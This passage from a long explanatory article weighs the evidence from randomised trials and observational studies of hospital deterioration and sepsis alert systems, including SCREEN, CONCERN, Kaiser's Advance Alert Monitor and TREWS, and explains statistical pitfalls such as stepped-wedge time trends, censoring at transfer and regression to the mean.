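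The last row shows an alarming difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 of 379 patients with an alert died, compared with 33 of 386 without one. Given the P value of 0.003, Wilson and colleagues consider chance an unlikely explanation.

That P value is too low, because it was calculated as if this were a single comparison chosen in advance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to check whether the effect varied between hospitals, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only afterwards. Six hospitals can be split into a pair and a group of four in 15 ways, so the probability that at least one pair would look this bad by chance is well above 0.003. Their planned test of whether the effect on deaths differed across the six hospitals gave a borderline P value of 0.05.

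The overall death rates were also identical, so if the death rate was higher with alerts in one group of hospitals, it had to be lower with alerts in the other. If we conclude that the alerts killed patients at the small hospitals, we have to at least consider that they saved some at the large ones, where the relative risk of death was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06), although few people would put much weight on that second finding.

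Still, the harm could be real. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk at the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58, but the confidence interval still excluded 1. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals had died, the same as in the group without alerts, so that group had not been unusually lucky. (The alert group may have been unusually unlucky, of course.)

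Nobody has found the mechanism behind the deaths. Fluid was the obvious possibility because it can flood the lungs, but accounting for it did not explain the deaths, nor did accounting for drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts. With only 92 deaths at the two hospitals, the analysis could easily miss a real cause. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts may distract doctors from more important care, or make them feel they must act when nothing is needed. Teaching hospitals may also have more safeguards against mistakes such as a wrong drug dose.

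A more specific alert might work better. The Yale pop-up did not name the drugs that could be damaging a patient's kidneys. Among patients already taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, 36% of the alert group received them again within a day, compared with 41% of the others. Chance could explain this difference. Wilson and colleagues contrast their alert with a successful programme for children that did identify such drugs.

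The hospitals' ethics boards allowed the trial to proceed without patients' consent because an alert seemed to carry minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues write that this assumption was wrong. That claim is stronger than their subgroup result supports, but they are right that hospitals had widely adopted these alerts without knowing whether they were safe.

### SCREEN: sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia

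Sepsis is a more promising target than kidney injury because doctors have a treatment for its cause. The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, tested sepsis alerts on 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Any two of these signs within 12 hours triggered it. It was therefore a detection alert, though the signs can indicate many serious illnesses besides sepsis.

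According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who had been trained to acknowledge it, document their assessment and consider treatment. On wards that had not yet started screening, the software ran without alerting staff.

SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, a form of cluster-randomised trial in which all wards start without the intervention and switch to it in random order. The researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five and switched on the alerts in one group after another, usually two months apart. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the intervention. But patients who receive the intervention are, on average, treated at a later date than those who don't, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through SCREEN.

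An invented example shows what this does to the results. Suppose screening prevents 15% of deaths, while the pandemic steadily raises the underlying death rate. Each cell gives the deaths among 10,000 patients:

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wards that switch early | 280, no screening | 272, screening | 306, screening |
| Wards that switch late | 280, no screening | 320, no screening | 306, screening |

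The three cells without screening average 293 deaths and the three with it average 295, so screening appears not to reduce deaths. Only the second period includes both screened and unscreened wards, and in that period the screened wards have 15% fewer deaths. Researchers therefore fit a model that estimates the trend over time and removes it.

The real trial had much the same pattern, according to Critical Care Reviews:

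| Outcome | Screening | No screening | Adjusted ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |
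| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 |

The confidence interval for the adjusted death ratio runs from 0.77 to 0.93. Some adjustment was necessary because 11.8% of the screened patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the model using the right trend for every ward. If the late-switching wards in the example had taken more of the COVID-19 patients in the second period, their 320 deaths would have had another cause, and a model that assumed the same trend everywhere would have counted the difference as an effect of screening.

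It would help to know whether the researchers fixed the model before they saw the results. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) published their *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* about three weeks after follow-up ended, although they may have settled it earlier.

The size of the benefit is also hard to explain by what staff did. By the adjusted estimate, screening prevented one death for every 206 patients, or about 143 in the whole trial (confidence interval roughly 70 to 210). Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% of patients on screened wards had an order for intravenous fluid, compared with 6.8% on the other wards, a difference of about 330 patients. About another 170 had an extra lactate test. To account for the lower mortality, fluid would have had to save more than two in five of the patients who received it because of the alert.

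Antibiotics would more plausibly explain the fall in deaths, but orders for them did not rise significantly in those 12 hours, probably because many patients were already being treated. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, adds that doctors assessed patients for sepsis after only a third of alerts, and that mortality fell in patients with and without a documented infection. The alert may have worked by getting nurses and doctors to talk about very sick patients, whatever was wrong with them. Part of the benefit may also be an artefact of the adjustment.

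There are some signs of extra treatment. Applying the adjusted ratios to the rates without screening gives about 7 more patients on dialysis, 1 or 2 more with *C. difficile* and 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 screened. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% of patients with a visible alert started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% of those with a silent one. But patients in both groups averaged about 84 of the 90 days without antibiotics, and resistant bacteria became less common, so the case for widespread overuse is weak. The extra resuscitation calls may mean that staff called for help more readily, rather than that more patients had cardiac arrests. Any doubts about the adjustment for deaths also apply to these outcomes.

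Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* says that a count of all deaths within 90 days would have been preferable. SCREEN counted patients as alive once they left hospital, so it missed anyone who went home and died the following week. Screened patients had slightly shorter stays (a median of 3.7 days versus 3.9), which could have left a few deaths uncounted.

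### The smaller sepsis trials

SCREEN was published too late to be included in the main meta-analysis of sepsis alerts, *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (2025). Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck searched for randomised trials up to June 2024 and found seven, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total. The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend screening and that guideline writers should reconsider their advice.

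The small trials' combined estimate is almost the same as SCREEN's. The two results don't conflict, because the small trials' combined data were compatible with a 16% reduction in deaths, no effect or a modest increase.

The four trials that measured time to antibiotics give more reason for doubt. Patients in the alert groups received antibiotics about five minutes (0.08 hours) sooner on average. If sepsis alerts save lives by speeding up antibiotics, five minutes is unlikely to be enough.

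### CONCERN: a score built on nurses' behaviour

The CONCERN system deliberately uses traces of clinicians' suspicion in the record, which an earlier section treated as a flaw because they let a model repeat what staff already know. Its score rises when nurses watch a patient more closely than the rules require, for example by measuring vital signs every two hours instead of every six, or when they withhold a scheduled heart drug because the pulse seems low for that patient. Nurses often notice changes in a patient before doctors do, and the score is meant to alert the rest of the team to their concern.

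The CONCERN score predicts deterioration within the next 24 hours. Software updates it every hour and displays it as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. There is no pop-up, and the hospitals did not change their rules about how staff should respond.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They reported a 35.6% lower risk of death with the score, and the version *Nature Medicine* published in 2025 gives the same figure. This figure comes from a hazard ratio of 0.644, which compares how quickly deaths occur among the patients still being followed in each group.

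| First event of the stay | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 |
| None of these, discharged alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.11 |

Each column adds up to the number of stays, so every stay appears once, under whatever happened first. A patient who moves to intensive care on Monday and dies there on Thursday counts as a transfer, not a death.

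Statisticians call this censoring. The analysis stops following patients when they are transferred and assumes that their later risk would have been the same as that of similar patients who stayed. That assumption is poor here, since staff transfer patients because they are getting worse. Suppose ten patients on a ward will die whatever anyone does. Without the score, four reach intensive care and six die before any transfer. With the score, staff notice the danger sooner, so seven reach intensive care and three die before any transfer. The recorded deaths fall from six to three, although all ten patients still die.

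By a rough estimate from the published numbers, the group with the score had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers, if the adjusted ratios are right. Censoring at transfer could explain the whole effect only if all of those extra patients died afterwards. If three in ten died, they would account for about 30 of the 100 missing deaths. Censoring could therefore produce part of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

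Sepsis and cardiac arrest also end the count, as transfers do. In each group, almost 2,100 patients had one of these three events first, and most of the deaths in the trial may have come later among these patients. If 20% of them died in both groups, total mortality would be about 1.8% with the score and 2.4% without it, a reduction of roughly a quarter. If 30% died in the group with the score and 20% in the other, the reduction would disappear. A gap that large seems unlikely, because earlier transfers should include some patients who are less ill. But Rossetti and colleagues do not give total deaths for each group in their 2024 paper.

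Summaries of the trial can obscure this. NEJM Journal Watch gives in-hospital mortality as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, and calculates that using the score for 250 patients would prevent one death. Those percentages are the 181 and 265 first-event deaths divided by the number of stays in each group.

A second problem is that Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort care order before any of the counted events. Staff can write such an order after seeing a red icon. If the score prompted earlier conversations about dying, some patients who then died would have been excluded from the group with the score, while similar patients in the other group stayed in. Comparing the excluded patients in each group would show whether this happened.

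The groups were also somewhat uneven after random assignment. Twelve of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 units that showed the score, and patients in the usual-care group had slightly more long-term illness. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences. Because patients often moved between units, the team assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. They had also planned to compare whole units over time, but Rossetti (2024) explains in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* that patients' movements between units made this impossible. The original plan already included the analysis of individual stays, so there is little reason to suspect that the team chose it to get a better result.

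Published comment has been mostly favourable. Liu, in a summary for JournalFeed, writes that the system works and saves lives. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason praises the trial but asks about the patients whom staff rescued early, "was that rescue ever going to be needed?" Her question applies to the extra transfers, some of which may have been unnecessary. Rossetti and colleagues have promised to share patient-level data with approved researchers, so an outside team could count every death and settle fairly quickly whether the system saves lives.

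### An alert from a heart tracing

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and most hospital patients have one. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that uses only this recording to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The patient's doctor received a warning if the estimated risk was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier research. About one in ten emergency and ward patients exceeded that level. The trial, in Taiwan, involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients.

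Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). This is the most straightforward of the three positive results, because the outcome was death from any cause and the adjusted ratio is consistent with the raw percentages. The benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk recordings, where the hazard ratio was 0.69. A working alert should produce that pattern, since doctors received no warning about the other patients.

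The confidence interval only just excludes 1, so a few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result inconclusive. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease compared with 2.4% of the control group, a reduction of more than 90%. If each group had about 800 such patients, there were roughly 2 deaths in the alert group and 19 in the control group. Hardly any treatment in cardiology works that well, so luck has probably exaggerated the difference.

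It is also unclear what the doctors did that saved lives. Doctors learn from the warning that a patient may die, but not why. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, yet in the French trial described earlier, a policy of sending more older patients to intensive care did not reduce deaths. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the mechanism needs further study. Many of them could profit from sales of the model outside Taiwan's military hospitals, which makes a trial by an independent team especially desirable.

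### Why some trials were positive

The four large trials differ in almost every respect, including which deaths they counted:

| Trial | What the alert reports | Change in care | Deaths, alert v no alert | Deaths counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yale kidney alerts | Kidney injury now | Slightly more fluids and tests | 8.9% v 8.9% | In hospital, within 14 days |
| SCREEN | Signs of severe illness now | Twice as many fluid orders after an alert | 3.2% v 3.1%, or 15% lower after adjustment | In hospital, within 90 days |
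| CONCERN | Deterioration within 24 hours | More transfers to intensive care | 0.55% v 0.95% | In hospital, as the first event |
| Electrocardiogram alerts | High risk of death | More intensive care for high-risk patients | 3.6% v 4.3% | Any cause, within 90 days |

Two prediction alerts have the clearest reductions in deaths, but smaller trials do not support a general rule that prediction works and detection doesn't. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested a prediction alert on eight medical units in St Louis. The alert went directly to the rapid response team, but the share of patients moved to intensive care was similar, at 17.8% with the alert and 18.2% when it was hidden. The blood pressure index is also a prediction alert, and it did not clearly protect patients' kidneys.

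Whether the response was compulsory doesn't explain the trials' different results either. Staff in SCREEN had a set procedure to follow, while those in CONCERN had only a coloured icon. The St Louis alert brought a specialist team, perhaps the most direct response of all, but made no difference to transfers. With only 571 patients, though, that trial could have missed a useful effect on survival.

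The change in care is a better guide. In all three positive trials, staff treated or moved noticeably more patients after an alert, whereas the Yale alerts barely altered treatment. An alert can't affect outcomes unless it changes care, but a change in care is not enough by itself, as the blood pressure trials showed. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* is another example. It tested reminders sent to doctors when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing recommended treatment, with 670 patients assigned to reminders and 707 to a control group. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose from 17.1% to 22.7%, while mortality was 8.4% with reminders and 8.3% without. A trial of this size could have detected only a very large effect on deaths.

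The most important factor is probably whether staff have an effective treatment to offer. Wilson and colleagues note that acute kidney injury has no proven remedy, so even a perfect alert would leave doctors with little to do except stop harmful drugs. A patient who is deteriorating for an unknown reason may have a treatable infection, a bleed or a failing heart, which an earlier examination may find. This would explain why general alerts did better than the kidney alert. However, the four trials differ in so many ways that almost any explanation will fit, and none compared one type of alert or response with another.

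Veeva's registry entry, *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, describes a trial of 25,668 participants in four groups, in which alerts go to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. Comparing the groups can show whether it matters who receives the alert and whether a second alert adds anything to the first.

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) studied a passive display of patients' changing risk, which required no response, over 10,422 visits to a heart ward. Patients whose score rose sharply stayed in hospital an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 for the others. That difference confirms that the score picks out sicker patients, but does not show whether the display helped them.

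*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a trial in South Korea of a model that predicts cardiac arrest. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company in Seoul. The trial will use a stepped-wedge design, so its result will again depend on how well the researchers adjust for changes over time.

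## How far can studies without randomisation be trusted?

Hospitals usually introduce an alert without a randomised trial. They switch it on and compare later patients with earlier ones, or with patients in hospitals that don't have it yet. Many published studies don't compare patient outcomes at all. The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine learning alerts. Three of them measured what happened to patients, and only one of those three used random assignment.

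A comparison without randomisation can still give the right answer, depending on what else differed between the two groups. Each design accounts for only some of these differences.

### Before and after a sepsis alert

The simplest design compares outcomes before and after the alert starts. Amusa and colleagues describe a study of this kind for COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model whose alerts nurses usually accepted. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis over 705 days before the alert started and 145 days after. The hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alert, a relative fall of 17%, or 22 extra survivors in five months.

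The study ran from January 2021 to April 2023. The earlier period included several waves of COVID-19, and the later one began only around December 2022. If fewer of the later patients had COVID-19, deaths would have fallen even without the alert. Statisticians call this kind of background change a secular trend. Researchers can estimate the trend from the earlier data and extend it forward, but that works only if nothing else changed at about the same time as the alert was introduced.

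The later period was also short. Twenty-two survivors at 1.9 per 100 implies about 1,160 patients. In a sample that size, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 4 points through chance alone.

The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis treatment rose by 5 percentage points. If that increase alone explained the fall in deaths, the treatment would have had to save nearly four in ten of the extra patients who received it. The alert may also have sped up treatment for patients who would have received all of it anyway, which would make the result easier to believe.

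Before-and-after studies don't always favour the alert. The Duke study of NEWS alerts used this design and found no significant change in intensive care transfers or deaths.

A comparison group from the same months removes any trend that affects everyone. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used one in a study of 2,740 patients on four units, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The software generated alerts for both groups but sent them to staff for only one. The study did not assign the groups at random, so one may have had sicker patients or more experienced nurses.

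### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

The largest outcome study of the Epic Deterioration Index, by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026 and covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals of the RWJBarnabas group. After the rollout, mortality among such patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

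Becker's Hospital Review reports that a score of 60 or more sends a text alert to the rapid response team's phones, bypassing the bedside nurse and the patient's own doctor. The group tried this at its main hospital from May 2023, then at three others, and introduced it everywhere in March 2024.

Much else changed in those years. Cheney (2024), in *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%*, lists a sepsis alert, a standard set of sepsis orders, a review of patients' deaths at every hospital, and work on ventilator care, staffing and bed numbers in intensive care. By June 2024, the group's chief medical officer had reported a 20% fall in hospital mortality over two years. The deterioration alert had been live across the group for only about three months by then, so it can hardly have caused most of that fall. The drop from 23.1% to 18.6% among high-risk patients is also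 about 20%. The two figures may cover different periods, but high-risk patients may simply have shared in a general improvement.

The rollout included more than an alert. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports the researchers' view that staff education, greater awareness and the alerts probably worked together. Training can help staff recognise a sick patient whether or not an alert sounds. The result may therefore be far too optimistic for a hospital that plans to switch on the score and change nothing else, though this matters less if the hospital plans to copy the whole programme.

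The group of patients who count as high risk can change as well. Suppose that after an alert goes live on the invented ward, nurses measure vital signs more often. More measurements give each patient more chances to reach the threshold, and 50 patients from the middle group now do so, with their real risk still at 6%:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who reach the threshold | 100 | 150 |
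| Of these, deteriorate | 24 | 27 |
| Rate among high-risk patients | 24% | 18% |
| Deteriorations on the whole ward | 50 | 50 |

The rate among high-risk patients falls by a quarter, although every patient has the same outcome as before.

Something of this kind seems to have happened in New Jersey. The raw percentages correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, but after adjustment for patients' risk the fall was 18%. About a quarter of the raw improvement therefore came from differences that the researchers could measure, and there may be others that they couldn't. An 18% fall in the odds would take mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, not to 18.6%. (The bias can also run the other way. If staff start to act on medium scores, fewer patients reach the top category, and those who still do are sicker.)

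Counting deaths among everyone admitted would remove this problem, because how often nurses take observations doesn't affect who is admitted. But most patients never trigger an alert, so any benefit is harder to detect in the whole group.

Regression to the mean is another source of error. Patients cross a threshold at a bad moment, and some would have improved without help. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients flagged on the ward had only a passing spike, from pain or a misread pulse. Those 40 look better at the next round of observations, and staff may credit the alert. Comparing two flagged groups avoids this error, since both contain such spikes.

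Hospitals that introduce an alert after a spell of high mortality will often see deaths fall, partly because such spells end, which makes the alert's effect harder to judge. Cheney describes how RWJBarnabas's leaders, coming out of the pandemic, analysed their mortality figures and saw that they could improve. A longer run of earlier data would show whether the starting point was unusual, and hospitals with similar figures but no alert would show how much of the fall would have happened without one.

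About 12 more stays per 100 included a rapid response call, which is the best evidence that the alert itself had an effect. For these extra calls to explain the whole adjusted fall in deaths, about 3 per 100, they would have had to save a life in roughly one in four of those stays. That is a high success rate for a bedside visit, but the alert may also have prevented deaths by bringing the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway.

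### Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout

Escobar, Liu and colleagues dealt with several of these problems in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020). They studied the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente introduced at 19 hospitals in Northern California, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019.

Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It triggers an alert when the estimate reaches 8%. At that threshold, it produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%.

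Ward staff don't see the score. A specially trained remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who has no assigned patients. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both, and the remote nurse keeps checking that the follow-up happens.

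For comparison, Escobar and colleagues applied the same formula to the records of hospitals that did not yet have the system, to identify patients who would have triggered an alert. This comparison group included 28,462 hospital stays, some from the year before the first launch, and the group with live alerts included 15,487. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the patients with a live alert had died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

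Everyone entered the study when their score crossed the same threshold, so brief spikes in the score should be about equally common in both groups. The staggered start, as in the SCREEN trial, helps to separate the alert's effect from changes over time that would have happened anyway. Adjusting for those changes, the hospital and the patients' illnesses reduced the apparent fall in deaths from 23% to 16%. Deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days of the alert both fell by 4.6 percentage points, so the programme did not just move deaths out of the hospital.

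Escobar and colleagues also looked at the roughly 505,000 stays in which patients never reached the threshold. If care had improved for everyone, these patients should have benefited too, but their risk of death did not clearly fall (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). This also gives some assurance that the programme didn't increase deaths among them by drawing staff attention away. However, the check can't rule out better treatment for the sickest patients, such as faster sepsis care, which would lower deaths only among those with high scores, just as a successful alert would. Intensive care admissions also fell by 6% among patients without an alert, so something besides the alert may have been changing.

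The order of the rollout was mostly not random. Kaiser started with the three hospitals expected to have the most events, in random order, and scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when the teams who set up the programme were available. If a hospital got an early place because it was well organised, it might already have been improving faster. Randomising the whole sequence would have removed that concern, but the researchers would still have had to estimate the trend over time.

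In the first four hospitals to start the programme, deaths after an alert fell from about 23% to 17%. In the last eight, which had had the programme for less than six months, they fell from about 20% to 12%. Staff usually get better at a new programme with practice, so the steeper fall in the newest hospitals would be unexpected if the programme were the whole cause.

Chance may be part of the reason, and so may Escobar and colleagues' decision to count patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. All 19 hospitals had the system by the study's last month, so if follow-up ended with the study, this rule would have made the alert group's death rate look lower than it was. The effect is too small to explain the main result. About 1,000 patients would have had their alert in that month, and at a 16% death rate the rule would have hidden at most 160 deaths, compared with about 2,450 in the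 alert group as a whole. The true number would be lower, because many of those deaths would have happened before follow-up ended.

A larger doubt is that nobody found what the programme changed. Vital-sign measurements, treatments and decisions about resuscitation were much the same in both groups. Escobar and colleagues write that they cannot rule out "broad institutional cultural change" as the cause. By contrast, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, found a change in care at a British hospital. Calls to the rapid response team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. But this was a before-and-after study of two ward areas, so it was much less able than Escobar and colleagues' study to separate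 the system's effect from trends over time.

### Patients whose alerts got a quick response

Another design compares patients who all had an alert, according to how staff responded. The best-known example is the 2022 study of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis model that monitored 590,736 patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of death 18.7% lower, in relative terms, than the other patients, after adjustment for how they presented and how ill they were.

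Scientific American called this work a trial whose results suggest that TREWS reduced mortality. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* goes further, stating that a trial "showed reduced sepsis mortality". But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm and when, so patients were not assigned to a quick or a slow response. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may already have been more likely to survive.

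An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis have an alert, and that confirming it quickly makes no difference to anyone. Some have clear signs of infection, and staff recognise these easily. Others have vague symptoms and a higher risk of death:

| Signs of sepsis | Confirmed within 3 hours: deaths | Not confirmed within 3 hours: deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
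| Clear | 48 of 480 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Vague | 32 of 160 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| **All** | **80 of 640 (12.5%)** | **60 of 360 (16.7%)** |

Quick confirmation appears to cut deaths by 25%, which is more than the published figure.

The Johns Hopkins researchers adjusted for presentation and severity, which would remove the whole error in this example. But real records leave things out. On a night with too few nurses, staff respond late to alerts, but antibiotics, blood tests and other care are late too, which could make a fast response to the alert look more helpful than it is. Other unrecorded differences could hide a benefit, for example if clinicians respond faster to the patients who look worst.

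Staff answered most TREWS alerts quickly, so the slow group is an unusual minority. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff entered an evaluation within one hour for 53% of 31,591 alerts over two years, and within three hours for 73%. They never evaluated 11%. The comparison group may also include patients whom a clinician evaluated promptly but wrongly judged not to have sepsis, and those are probably the hardest cases to diagnose.

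Timing adds a further bias, because patients must survive until someone confirms their alert to be counted in the quick group. A patient who dies two hours after an unanswered alert is therefore counted as unconfirmed. Researchers can avoid this bias by counting deaths only from three hours after the alert for every patient, which leaves out the earliest deaths.

Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would estimate the value of a quick response, because every patient in the analysis had an alert. Most hospitals want to know whether the alert itself helps. Without TREWS, staff might have found many of the same patients just as fast. To measure the alert's effect, researchers have to compare all patients with a visible alert, answered or not, with all those whose alert stays hidden. The Yale kidney trial did this with random assignment. Even then, doctors who see alerts for some patients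 may become more watchful with the rest, which would make a useful alert look less effective.

### Just above and just below the threshold

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses the alert's threshold as a substitute for random assignment. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied four medical units at Stanford Hospital, where an Epic Deterioration Index of 65 prompted the nurse and doctor to review the patient together. The two clinicians had a checklist of possible causes, but the programme required no particular treatment.

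A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 65, a patient whose score peaks at 65.1 gets an alert and one whose score peaks at 64.9 does not, though the two are almost the same and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them. Researchers can plot the rate of bad outcomes against the highest score of each stay, then fit one line to the patients below 65 and another to those above. Without the alert, risk should rise smoothly with the score. If the line for patients below 65 reaches 40% at the threshold and the line for those above starts at 30%, the alert has apparently prevented 10 bad outcomes per 100 patients.

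Of 9,938 admitted patients, Gallo and colleagues analysed the 963 who scored within 7 points of the threshold of 65. They estimated that the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest dropped by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

The design fails if patients on either side of the threshold differ in some other way, but several checks found no sign of this. Age and long-term illness did not jump at the threshold of 65, and patients did not bunch on one side of it. The researchers also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores were calculated without triggering alerts, either before the programme started or on other units. These patients should show no drop at the threshold, and the estimate was a statistically insignificant rise of 2.7 points. Trends over time don't threaten the result either, because patients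 on both sides came from the same units over the same months.

The remaining problem is mostly imprecision. The interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one, and it includes zero when the analysis covers patients more than 9 points from the threshold. Including more patients reduces the role of chance, but they are less alike and a straight line may fit them badly. Death alone fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, so we can't tell from this study whether the alert saved lives.

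The choice of outcome also affects what the 10.4 points mean. Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey the call was the treatment and the rise in calls was a sign that the programme worked. If a Stanford alert brings a nurse and a doctor to the bedside, they may no longer need to call the team, so the count of bad outcomes can fall even if patients do no better. Transfers to intensive care are less open to this objection. They fell by an estimated 7.5 points, but the interval around that estimate includes zero.

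The result applies only to patients with scores near the threshold of 65, which about 8% of patients reached. Gallo and colleagues suggest that patients far above the threshold may look so ill that staff don't need an alert, while those far below it may have little to gain. They propose moving the threshold from time to time and repeating the analysis, which would show the effect at other levels of risk.

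### When randomisation is hard

Some programmes are difficult to randomise. Kaiser's involved new nursing posts, training and changes to palliative care, and Escobar and colleagues had neither the technical means nor the organisation's approval to randomise individual patients. Randomising hospital units can also be difficult. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the plan for a study of an Epic alert at a 605-bed hospital, notes that doctors there spend most of the day moving between units. A doctor who gets alerts on one unit may treat patients on another differently, which would make the alert's effect harder to measure.

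Studies without randomisation can also be much larger than trials. Kaiser's study had nearly 44,000 stays with a real or hypothetical alert, compared with 571 patients in the St Louis trial. A large rollout can reveal an effect in ordinary hospitals with ordinary staff. The regression discontinuity design also costs very little, because most hospitals already have a threshold and a record of every score.

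But a large sample reduces only chance error. If a secular trend accounts for half of an apparent benefit, a study with ten times as many patients will estimate the same inflated benefit more precisely. Pooling studies has the same limitation. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.81, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.91. Most of those studies were presumably not randomised, since the search described in an earlier section found only seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts in any setting. The narrow confidence interval doesn't account for biases the studies may share.

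The individual results are very similar. Deaths fell by 16% at Kaiser and 17% in San Diego, and ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% fall for patients flagged in London hospitals, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The SCREEN trial's adjusted estimate was 15%. Alerts may prevent about one death in seven among the patients they flag. Alternatively, hospitals may tend to introduce alerts while they are improving in other ways, and those with disappointing results may be slower to publish. SCREEN can't show which explanation is right, because its own estimate depends on an adjustment for time.

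The practical case against randomising is also weaker than it was. When the intervention is only a software alert, the software can randomise whether it appears, as in the Yale trial. Escobar and colleagues themselves note that randomising individual patients had recently become feasible. If a programme needs new staff at each site and a hospital group can't launch it everywhere at once, the group can draw lots for the order, as Kaiser did for three of its 19 hospitals.

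## How does acting on a score change its apparent accuracy?

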